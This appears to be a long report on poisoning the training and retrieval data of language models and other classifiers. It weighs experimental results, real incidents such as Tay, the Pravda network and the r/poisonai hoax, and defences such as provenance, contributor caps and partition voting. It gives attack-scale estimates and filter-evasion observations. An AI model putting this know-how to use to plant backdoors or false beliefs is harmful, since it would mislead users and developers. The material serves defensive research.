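Models without poison preferred the attacker's choice 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added.

| Parameters | 0.001% poisoned | 0.01% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
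| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest poisoned share, larger models seem more vulnerable, but their larger datasets also contained more poison. The amount of poison predicts the results better than its share of the data. The smallest model's preference moved by 9.5 points after training on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, which were 0.01% of its data. The largest model's preference moved by 11.2 points after training on about 520,000, which were 0.001% of its data. Training on twenty times as much data, including more genuine text about Boeing and Airbus, didn't visibly weaken the poison, though the larger models' faster learning may have hidden some dilution.

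Fine-tuning the models on clean conversations, including some about safety, removed much of the effect. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shifts of one to three points in the large models could be due to chance, because there were so few test questions.

Most of these tests used poison formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily find. The researchers also tried plain questions and answers without labels. These worked nearly as well before fine-tuning, adding 17 to 20 points, but had practically no effect on the two largest models after fine-tuning.

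False beliefs did survive later training in Zhang, Rando and colleagues' experiment, so developers can't rely on fine-tuning to remove them.

The training results also give a better estimate of how large a comment campaign would have to be. The largest model's dataset contained about 52 billion tokens, so a share of 0.001% is about 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. With a 0.13% chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to try about 8 million pages to move the model's preference by 11 points. Fine-tuning would then remove most of that shift. A share of 0.1% would take nearly 800 million attempts.

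### What the simulation leaves out

Graf and colleagues assumed that every comment would still be on the page when the crawler arrived. They posted comments on private copies of blogging software and confirmed that the text reached the extracted page, but those copies had no moderators. Real websites have spam filters, posting limits and owners who delete advertising. If these stopped nine in ten comments, the attacker would need 1.9 million attempts instead of 190,000. Operators of comment services might also block an attacker who posted thousands of similar comments in a short time.

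The simulation tested only the removal of duplicate pages, which wouldn't catch one comment repeated on thousands of different pages. A pipeline that checked for repeated passages might catch it, unless the attacker varied the wording.

The results also come from a single pipeline, and others can behave very differently. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested text from Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers plausible text and code with deliberate errors. They ran it through their own reconstructions of three public pipelines. DCLM-baseline kept 0.1% of the texts, FineWeb 13.0% and C4 50.8%, compared with 0.2%, 8.7% and 15.3% of ordinary crawled pages. FineWeb and C4 kept a larger share of the poisoned text mainly because it was all in English, while most of the crawl was not.

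The same study found that filters for program code are no better at spotting errors. The researchers checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found defects in 66.5% of the sample. A public code-filtering pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also checked real data and found that, between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three websites that serve such material to crawlers. One of the sites runs Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages filled with scrambled text. Common Crawl had saved some of that site's pages in 2025, early enough for them to enter the published FineWeb dataset.

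Two of the 2025 crawls had captured 36 pages of the maze. The researchers searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of the 36. This is close to the 1.1 pages they would expect, since their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters had kept 3.0% of the maze's pages. One page is limited evidence, but it shows that material made to obstruct AI training has reached a real training set.

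In this case the people who wrote the text also owned the websites, so they didn't have to get past a moderator, as a commenter might. Neither study could test the private pipelines of the leading AI companies, whose crawlers and filters may let through much more or much less.

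## Case reports: poisoning attempts outside the laboratory

People who wanted to obstruct AI training produced the page of scrambled text that reached FineWeb, but nobody has shown that it changed a model. Most reports of poisoning outside the laboratory have a similar gap. Readers can find it by asking whether somebody added the data deliberately, whether the data entered training, whether it changed the system's behaviour, and who confirmed each step.

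### Tay, a chatbot that repeated its users

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets.

In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a blog post by Peter Lee of its research division, Microsoft apologised for what Tay had posted. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Lee as blaming "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. PCWorld pointed out that Lee didn't say how the attack worked.

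Some of Tay's offensive tweets came from its "repeat after me" command, which made it post whatever the user typed next. These tweets are not evidence that Tay had learned anything, because the command would have worked just as well on the first message it received.

According to the entry on Tay in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the chatbot used its conversations as training data, users skewed this data with the "repeat after me" command, and Tay then used offensive language unprompted with innocent users. Tay's website had also claimed that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

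Unprompted abuse from Tay would be better evidence of learning than a repeated phrase, but it wouldn't prove that Microsoft had retrained the model, because a chatbot can store users' messages and reuse them as replies while the model stays the same. Some of Tay's answers may not have come from users at all. It gave almost identical replies about Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video-game culture, and the website Gizmodo thought it seemed "hard-wired" to reject the campaign. It is still unclear whether users' messages entered training, so the ATLAS entry goes further than Microsoft's own account.

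### False reports to Gmail and odd files on VirusTotal

Google has described attacks much like those in the running example. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led the company's anti-abuse research, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". There had been at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

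Google runs the filter and can see who sends reports, so its account is good evidence that spammers deliberately tried to poison the data, but weaker evidence that they succeeded. Bursztein described the campaigns as attempts to skew the classifier, but didn't say how many of the false reports Google had trained on or whether the filter had become worse. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have the reports or the filter.

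The VirusTotal case is harder to interpret. VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a file and have many antivirus programs scan it. Security firms train their own detectors on these files and the scan verdicts, so one upload can become training data for several companies.

According to an ATLAS case study reproduced in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed a group of unusual files from one family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment). The files all had the same compile time, and the researchers found that somebody had used metame, a program that rewrites code, to make variants of one original. The variants' code was between 74% and 98% alike. Some wouldn't run, but antivirus vendors still classified them as the same ransomware.

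Somebody clearly made these files on purpose, but perhaps not to poison anything. People also use programs like metame to disguise malware, and uploading the results to VirusTotal is an easy way to see which antivirus programs fail to detect them. A version of the case study headed *added VirusTotal case-study* states that the files poisoned the dataset that models use to recognise the ransomware. Its evidence is that several vendors assigned the files to that family.

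That shows how the vendors labelled the new files, not that their detectors had changed. The labels may even have been right, since a broken copy of ransomware may still be mostly ransomware code. Showing harm would require comparing a detector's verdicts on other files before and after it trained on the new ones. McAfee's researchers are credible witnesses to the uploads, but no vendor has publicly confirmed that the files damaged its model.

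Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed in the laboratory that an attack through VirusTotal is feasible. They put small pieces of malicious patterns into harmless programs, which made antivirus engines label the programs as malware. Detectors trained on those labels then learned the mistakes. Most malware authors would want the opposite effect, making malware look harmless, but a company could use this attack against a competitor's product.

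### Telling retrieval from training

Many recent reports of poisoning concern chatbots and search engines that use retrieval, fetching web pages to answer a question. If a false page disappears from the search results, it normally stops affecting the answers, because the page didn't change the model.

Timing often shows whether a chatbot retrieved a claim or learned it in training. A developer needs months to collect text, filter it, train a model and release it, so an answer that repeats a page published yesterday almost certainly comes from retrieval. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, they can hardly have learned it in training that quickly.

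A more direct test is to ask the same question with web search turned off. If the false answer persists, and a model trained before the page existed gives a different one, the page may have been in the training data. Researchers can also give a model the beginning of a document and see whether it continues with the exact text, which it could rarely do without having been trained on a copy. Citations alone aren't a reliable test, because a chatbot may cite a page for something it had already learned, or use a retrieved page without citing it.

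Retrieval is a much easier target than training data. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which 13 words retrieved from a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could often make AI agents produce spam. An attacker who targets retrieval needs one page that ranks well for the right question, while poisoning training data requires getting hundreds or thousands of documents past a developer's filters and then waiting for the next model.

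### The Pravda network and two audits

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to a company in Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Very few people read them, and one of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

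The American Sunlight Project suspected that the articles were meant for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The evidence of intent is circumstantial. It includes the sites' low readership, the network's efforts to rank highly in search results, and a January 2025 talk in which John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But the sites may have few readers only because they are unsuccessful, and the network may have sought high search rankings to attract human visitors.

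The best-known test of the network's influence is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. One prompt was a neutral question, one assumed the claim was true, and one tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 responses, debunked it in 48.22%, and gave no useful answer in 18.22%.

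Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues replied in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2025 with *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim. They then put 13 prompts to each of four chatbots, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland.

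| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Responses that repeated a false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Responses that linked to the Pravda network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The audits agree much more closely on how often chatbots cited the network than on how often they repeated its claims. The repetition rate depends heavily on the prompts and the scoring. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to elicit misinformation, and NewsGuard counted a false claim as repeated even if the chatbot also urged caution. At least 95 of the 151 false answers contained no link to the Pravda network. Some of the chatbots didn't cite sources, but a chatbot may also have repeated a claim because another site carried it or because it was prompted to.

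Alyukov and colleagues think "data voids" explain most of the links they found. A data void is a topic that few reliable sources have written about, so a search returns whatever there is. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no links in 96 responses. Five prompts about obscure details found mainly in Pravda stories produced 20 of the 34 links, in 160 responses, and five of NewsGuard's prompts produced the other 14. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared for all kinds of prompts.

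A data void can explain why a chatbot chose a Pravda page, but somebody still had to put the page there, so the void doesn't necessarily rule out LLM grooming. An attacker would expect to do best where there is least genuine text to compete with, just as a spammer can shift a filter's score for "allotment" more easily than its score for "meeting". *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes LLM grooming as an attempt to influence chatbots by targeting data voids.

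The disagreement is about whether the network deliberately targets voids. Alyukov and colleagues point out that it translates material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while a campaign designed to exploit voids would presumably concentrate on obscure topics. But a network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids even without looking for them. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out deliberate targeting and that their audit was small. Its 416 responses come from only 13 prompts, so changing a few prompts could have changed the result considerably.

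Neither audit is evidence of poisoned training data. In one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, only two weeks before NewsGuard published the audit on 6 March. That is far too little time for the article to have entered the training data of a released model. NewsGuard said at the start of its report that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", although it later discussed training data as well. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* retells the finding as if the articles had entered the chatbots' training data.

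### Whether Pravda articles have entered training

DFRLab, the digital research laboratory of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, searched Common Crawl for more direct evidence. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the number of English-language Pravda articles in the archive had risen from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later. The network makes its pages easy to collect by giving crawlers a full directory of them.

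Articles in the archive won't necessarily end up in a training set. But even if a developer's filters removed nine in ten of them, about 4,000 would remain, many more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly, Rando and colleagues' experiment. However, no genuine text in that experiment taught the model a different response to the backdoor's trigger, whereas a great deal of genuine reporting contradicts most false claims about the war in Ukraine.

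DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from the articles. It needed a large base model, one released without training in conversation, because such models continue a text more faithfully than chatbots do. It chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but that model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

DFRLab instead tested older propaganda. It gave the model the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model also nearly reproduced a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster.

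These tests are good evidence that state propaganda entered a model's training data, but they don't show that anyone put it there to influence AI. RT publishes openly for human readers, and it published this article before the public paid much attention to chatbots' sources. The tests also don't show that the model gives the article's claims as answers to questions, since a model can complete a famous speech word for word without repeating the speech's claims in its answers.

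DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any pages from a site in the Russian propaganda campaign known as Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of them. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising their wording. Common Crawl also archived many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, without their articles, because the articles load only when a browser runs the page's code. Adverts were missing from the pages that Graf and colleagues studied for the same reason.

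DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which is true if it means that propaganda is present. It also says the only remedy is to retrain the whole model. That is too strong, because in the experiments on backdoors, a modest amount of later training sometimes removed most of the effect, at least when the developers knew what to look for.

Claims from Pravda sites may also reach training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia articles cited Pravda sites as sources. If an editor repeats a claim from one of these sites, it can enter a training set even if the developer has excluded every Pravda site. At least one developer does exclude them, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, lists the network among the domains filtered out.

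### Poison Fountain

When the Poison Fountain project started in January 2026, its members openly stated that they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (quoted in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, Landymore, 2026). They ask website owners to pass the project's faulty text and code on to crawlers. An anonymous member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that people at major US AI companies were behind the project, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

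Zhang and colleagues found that Common Crawl captured 14 documents from the project's own feed between January and June 2026, ten of them code and four text. They also found one website that someone else had set up to pass on the project's material, but Common Crawl had no record of that site. The project seems to depend heavily on one person, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit group and released 11 new versions of the generator between February and June.

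Fourteen documents are a tiny share of six crawls of roughly 2 billion pages each. Their number would matter more if they all trained a model toward the same behavior, as the documents in a backdoor attack do. But Poison Fountain generates new material with different errors for every request. This is closer to indiscriminate poisoning, where the damage depends on the poisoned share of the data.

AI companies' own crawlers may have saved far more of the material, or blocked it altogether. The researchers couldn't look for it in FineWeb either, because the crawls behind that dataset end in June 2025, and they didn't train a model on it. Independent evidence therefore confirms that the material reached a public archive, but not that it entered a training set or made any model worse.

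Supporters are more confident than this evidence justifies. Zhang and colleagues found that 39.5% of threads in the project's Reddit group contained claims that it was working, while only 16.3% contained scepticism. In other threads about such tools, people disagreed about whether developers' filters would catch the output. Both sides could be partly right, since filters vary greatly in how much of the text they let through.

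### The false report of Donald Trump's death

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai post absurd falsehoods and treat them as true, hoping that AI systems will repeat them. The group started in January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by June. One of its favourite stories was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In a later version, President Donald Trump had caught the disease from Vance and died on 7 June.

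The story reached the search engine DuckDuckGo later that month. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), DuckDuckGo's Search Assist feature stated that both men had died of rabies. It cited an article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News story about an Ohio man who did die of the disease. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* calls WKNA49 an official news channel, but *When the Internet Lies to AI* describes it as a fake local news website.

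A published screenshot shows the false answer to the query "when did trump die of rabies". Hardly any reliable source would discuss the date of something that hadn't happened, so the query fell into a data void. Gray (2026) reports in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* that the false answer also appeared when people asked whether the president was dead. That would be more worrying, because anyone might ask that question after hearing a rumour.

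Confirmation of this case is unusually clear because it came from DuckDuckGo itself. The company said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the result and planned further changes. According to the company's help page, Search Assist looks for relevant web pages and uses a language model to write a short answer from what it finds, so this was a case of retrieval.

Several accounts nevertheless suggest that the model itself was poisoned. Gray, who calls the group r/poison, writes that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed" the information. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the answer to "poisoned training or input data". This leaves open the most important question about the case, which is whether the false story was in the model's training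 data or only in its input. A reader who counted such entries would greatly overestimate how often people have poisoned a model.

The group may still affect models that are later trained on Reddit posts. Its members have published many dozens of posts saying that Vance is dead, but those models would also train on a vast amount of text in which he is alive. One could test for an effect by turning off web search and asking the same questions of models trained on data from before and after June 2026. Models would probably be more likely to learn a false claim about someone less famous.

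### Artists who alter their own pictures

Some contributors say they are only protecting their work. Nightshade, a free program from researchers at the University of Chicago, alters pictures in small ways that people can barely see. An image generator that trains on a picture of a dog altered this way may learn features of a cat under the caption "dog". If it trains on enough such pictures, it starts to draw cats when people ask for dogs. According to Zhang and colleagues, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the response to one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, and people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

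Using Nightshade counts as targeted poisoning by contribution under the definition used so far. Its developers present it as a way to make training on pictures without permission more expensive. Artists post altered copies of their own work on their own pages, and a model developer who respects their wishes never trains on them. If a model developer collects the pictures anyway, the effect is the same whether the artist meant to protect a portfolio or to damage the model.

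Motives can be just as unclear when the contributor is a business. Robbie Fordyce, who studies media at Monash University, told Gray that the Reddit group's activity is functionally similar to companies' efforts to get AI systems to mention their brands.

The many downloads show that people wanted the tool, but not how many altered pictures entered training sets or what effect they had. The evidence that it works comes from laboratory tests, and later research found that protections of this kind become weaker when developers adapt their training or just enlarge the pictures first. Zhang and colleagues also found posts by supporters of AI who reported removing such protection or training on protected pictures without trouble. Those reports are no more reliable than the claims of success by opponents of AI.

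### Why confirmed cases are rare

An outsider can usually establish that somebody published false or altered data, and can sometimes find it in a public archive. Evidence that a model was trained on the data is usually private, because operators of commercial crawlers don't publish what they collect and most leading AI companies don't publish their training data. DFRLab's text-completion test can show that a model has memorised a document, but a document can influence a model without being memorised, and no outside test can reconstruct the full training set.

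The companies could look for poisoning attempts, but they have little reason to publish what they find. An announcement would embarrass them and might tell attackers which methods work. They generally have no duty to make the attempts public either. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, but the term covers harms such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that found a few thousand planted documents before training would probably not have to report them.

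Even a company that examined its model carefully might miss a successful attack, because the result can look like the false statements that language models sometimes make up on their own. Alyukov and colleagues considered whether the false answers in their audit had been made up this way. They thought it unlikely, because several chatbots gave the same false answers and none of the answers contained invented web addresses, but they couldn't rule it out. It would be even harder to tell whether someone had planted an error if there were only one wrong answer from one model.

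The known cases are a poor guide to how common poisoning is. Protesters and pranksters announce what they are doing, and propagandists publish so much that researchers notice. Some of them also have an interest in exaggerating their success, as Alyukov and colleagues say of Russian disinformation campaigns. A criminal who had taught a spam filter to accept one kind of message would have good reason to say nothing, and the email provider might see only a little more spam than usual.

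## Defences that limit or trace contributors, and how they have been tested

A provider that can't tell a poisoned message from a genuine one may still know who sent it, when it arrived and how much else the same account has supplied. Several defences use this information instead of the message's content, so they don't need a definition of poison. Their main weakness is that one attacker can pretend to be many people.

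### Recording where data came from

For each message, the email provider's provenance record might list the server that sent it, the accounts that reported it, the times of the reports and every dataset that has included it. The provider needs this record to limit what each account supplies, or to find an attacker's messages afterwards, but the record doesn't remove any poison by itself.

Marshall and colleagues' 2019 guidance told engineers to ask whether they could trace a problem in their data back to the point where it entered the dataset. The most prominent recent guidance is NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued with international partners. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary, *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025), it highlights three risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. It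 recommends provenance checks and digital signatures for datasets from other organisations. A signature shows who supplied a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the supplier was honest. This is all professional advice, and none of it tests how well provenance works.

Murphy, Roedig and colleagues (2023) ran a small test in *Towards trust-based data weighting in machine learning*. They gave each training example a trust score of 10 or 1, standing in for a score based on its provenance, and gave low-scoring examples less weight in training. In data on Californian house prices, they marked between 10% and 90% of the entries as low-trust, then shifted the recorded locations of about half of those entries two degrees north. The model that used the scores could predict prices better than one trained only on the trusted entries.

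The test favoured the method because about half of the low-trust entries were still correct and worth keeping. The researchers also assigned the trust scores themselves and gave every altered entry a low one, but a real spammer might use old accounts with good records.

### Limits on each contributor

Suppose the provider trains on 10,000 new messages a night and accepts at most 1% of them from any one account. A spammer with one account can supply 100 messages, but a spammer with thirty accounts can supply 3,000, or 30% of the total, without exceeding the limit on any of them. If the spammer supplies a fraction v of the messages, the averaging detector's centre can move at most v/(1 − v) radii on average, so the extra accounts raise this maximum from about 0.01 to 0.43 radii.

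A cap per account limits an attacker only as far as accounts are hard to get. An attacker can get around it by opening many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If the provider accepted just one message from each account, the spammer would need 3,000 accounts to supply the same 30% of messages. The provider could also ask for a phone number or ignore new accounts. These measures make the attack more expensive, but they also shut out some honest customers.

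A cap on each account's share of all mail doesn't protect rare kinds of message very well, even if every account belongs to a different person, because 100 malicious messages a night could still outnumber the genuine ones about gardening. The provider could set a separate cap for each topic, but the gardening society may send most of the genuine messages about gardening, so it would reach the limit first.

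On the web, the nearest equivalent of an account is a website. Capping each site at 1% of the training data would not have prevented the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, which took only 250 documents, far less than 1% of the data. A limit of ten documents per site would force an attacker to use 25 sites, but it would also discard nearly all of Wikipedia. An attacker could also avoid any per-site limit by leaving one comment on each of 250 blogs, because each comment would count towards the blog's total.

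### Waiting before training on new data

Delaying the release of data gives people time to find and remove malicious contributions. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia could freeze a copy of each article, wait, apply any corrections trusted moderators made in the meantime, and then release the snapshot. The corrections have to come from trusted moderators because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete genuine text. They estimated from past edits that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

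They also suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker couldn't time an edit to just before the copy. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, which is about a tenth of the day, so a malicious edit would have roughly a one in ten chance of being copied. However, an attacker with several accounts could keep restoring the edit, and ten edits lasting 2.5 hours each would cover the whole day.

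These figures are calculations, not results from a trial on Wikipedia. They describe an average article, but an attacker can choose an obscure one or a language edition with few moderators. Delay works less well for a general web crawl, because most pages have no moderator to correct them during the wait.

A delay relies on somebody noticing the poison, but the provider can also use dates to limit attacks that nobody notices. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) proves limits on the effect of attacks that start too late or don't last long enough. In a simple version, the provider trains a separate model on each month's mail and lets the latest 24 models vote on new messages. If a spammer poisons three months of mail, at most three votes can change. A classification that would have won by 18 votes to 6 would still win by at least 15 to 9, however many accounts the spammer used.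 The spammer could still succeed by continuing for longer.

### Checking that files haven't changed

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. The publisher of an image dataset can list one for each web address, and anyone who downloads the pictures can compute the codes again and discard any picture whose code doesn't match. If the codes come from a cryptographic function such as SHA-256, an attacker who buys an expired domain can't in practice replace its pictures with different ones that pass this check.

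The check also rejects pictures that have changed for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files of CC3M with the versions available for download in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Requiring an exact match would have discarded 62% of the surviving pictures, many of which may only have been resized or compressed again. A perceptual hash, a code that stays the same after small changes, would keep more of them, but attackers can design pictures to fool it.

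People who download a dataset also have to verify the checksums. Two older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already included them, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset could verify them. The terminology that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST (2025) recommends this check for datasets downloaded from the web. The check only detects changes, so it cannot detect a picture that was already poisoned when the publisher listed it.

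### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to limit the effect of added examples without knowing who sent them. It has three steps:

1. Compute a number from the contents of each example by a fixed rule, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all k models and return the most common answer.

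To split messages into 100 parts, the rule could add up the numerical codes of each message's characters and use the last two digits of the sum as the part number. The rule must depend only on the example itself, so that adding one message can't move another to a different part. Levine and Feizi also fix the order of the examples and the random choices in training, so that training on the same part always produces the same model.

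Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 that a message is legitimate. A new training example enters one part, so it can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches sides, which reduces the margin of 40 by two. Leaving ties aside, the number of additions that the answer is certain to withstand is

(70 − 30)/2 = 20

After 19 additions, the vote is still at least 51 to 49. After 20 it could be tied, and reversing it takes at least 21. The proof holds whatever the added examples look like. It also holds if the attacker knows the rule and chooses which part each example enters, because it assumes that every example goes where it does the most damage. The limit also covers deletions, and replacing an example counts as two changes.

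The proof holds only up to a certain number of malicious examples, which a spammer with thirty accounts could exceed by sending more messages. The provider could instead put all the messages from one account in the same part. The same argument then shows that the 70–30 vote withstands any number of messages from 19 accounts, though thirty accounts might still overturn it.

### What the guarantee costs

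The certified number for an input is the number of additions or deletions that provably can't change its classification. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Certified changes |
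|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

With k models, the certified number can't exceed k/2, even if they all agree. Splitting the data into more parts raises this ceiling but leaves each model with less data, so the models make more mistakes and their votes are more divided. On GTSRB, which has 43 kinds of sign, each model trained on an average of about 18 images of each kind with 50 parts, and about nine with 100 parts.

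The loss of accuracy was greater on a harder task. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, reduced in size, in 1,000 classes. A single model classified 52.5% of the test pictures correctly. Splitting the data into three parts lowered accuracy to 35.9% and guaranteed protection against at most one added picture. Splitting it into 16 parts lowered accuracy to 18.3% and guaranteed protection against at most eight. Training took less time than for the single model because Wang and Feizi used smaller networks, but classifying the test pictures with 16 models took about six to eight times as long.

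They suggest estimating how many parts are possible by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs. If the email provider has a million messages and a good spam filter needs 50,000, it can split the messages into 20 parts, so the guarantee can cover at most ten added messages.

Later methods improve on these numbers somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), for instance, strengthens the guarantees by using each example in several overlapping training sets. But there may be little room for large improvements, because if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, splitting and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models need as few examples as possible to learn.

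Voting can also help beyond what the proof guarantees, because one poisoned example usually isn't enough to change a model. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor triggered by a black square. With 32 poisoned pictures, it worked 70% of the time on a single model and 23% on the 16-part vote. With 384 poisoned pictures, or 0.03% of the data, it worked at least 97% of the time on both.

### Rare examples get outvoted

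If the Welsh gardening newsletter occurs once in the provider's data, only one of 100 models trains on it. The other 99 have to classify the next issue without having seen one, and if most of them get it wrong, the vote will be wrong too. Even if every model could learn the newsletter from a single issue, the provider would need about 70 different issues, assigned at random, to reach half of the models. Identical copies wouldn't help, because the rule would put them all in the same part.

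A spammer's isolated message has little effect for the same reason. But splitting the data also largely prevents the model from memorising rare examples, which is necessary under Feldman's theory. The accuracy figures above are averages over whole test sets, so they don't show how much of the lost accuracy was on rare examples.

### Voting with language models

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to fine-tuning in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They took 50,000 examples of an agent choosing which software tool to use, divided them into 500 parts of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid command. The highest possible figure with 500 copies is 250,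 so nearly all the copies must have agreed.

The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on all the data, so it doesn't show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. The guarantee is also only that an answer won't change, not that it is right. Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware.

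Guarantees for longer answers are much weaker, because a change to one token can alter every token after it. Ghitu and Wicker took a dataset of human preferences between answers and split it into 20 parts. With the basic voting method, an average of about six tokens at the start of an answer were certified against one changed example, and half a token or less against nine. The vote did better against a real attack that manipulated 10% of the preference data. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time on single models but less than 6% of the time on the vote.

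Every copy started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in all of them and the vote wouldn't remove it. Splitting the pretraining data as well would be far more expensive. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents needs at least 500 models. If Souly and colleagues' largest dataset, with 260 billion tokens, were split into 500 parts, each would have 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 26 million parameters, while the model they trained on the full dataset had 13 billion.

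Using fewer parts might still make the attack harder, though neither research group tested this. With ten parts, each model would be trained on about 25 of the 250 documents, and in Souly and colleagues' experiment even 100 were too few. An attacker who wanted 250 in each of six of the ten parts would have to supply 1,500.

### Going back after an attack

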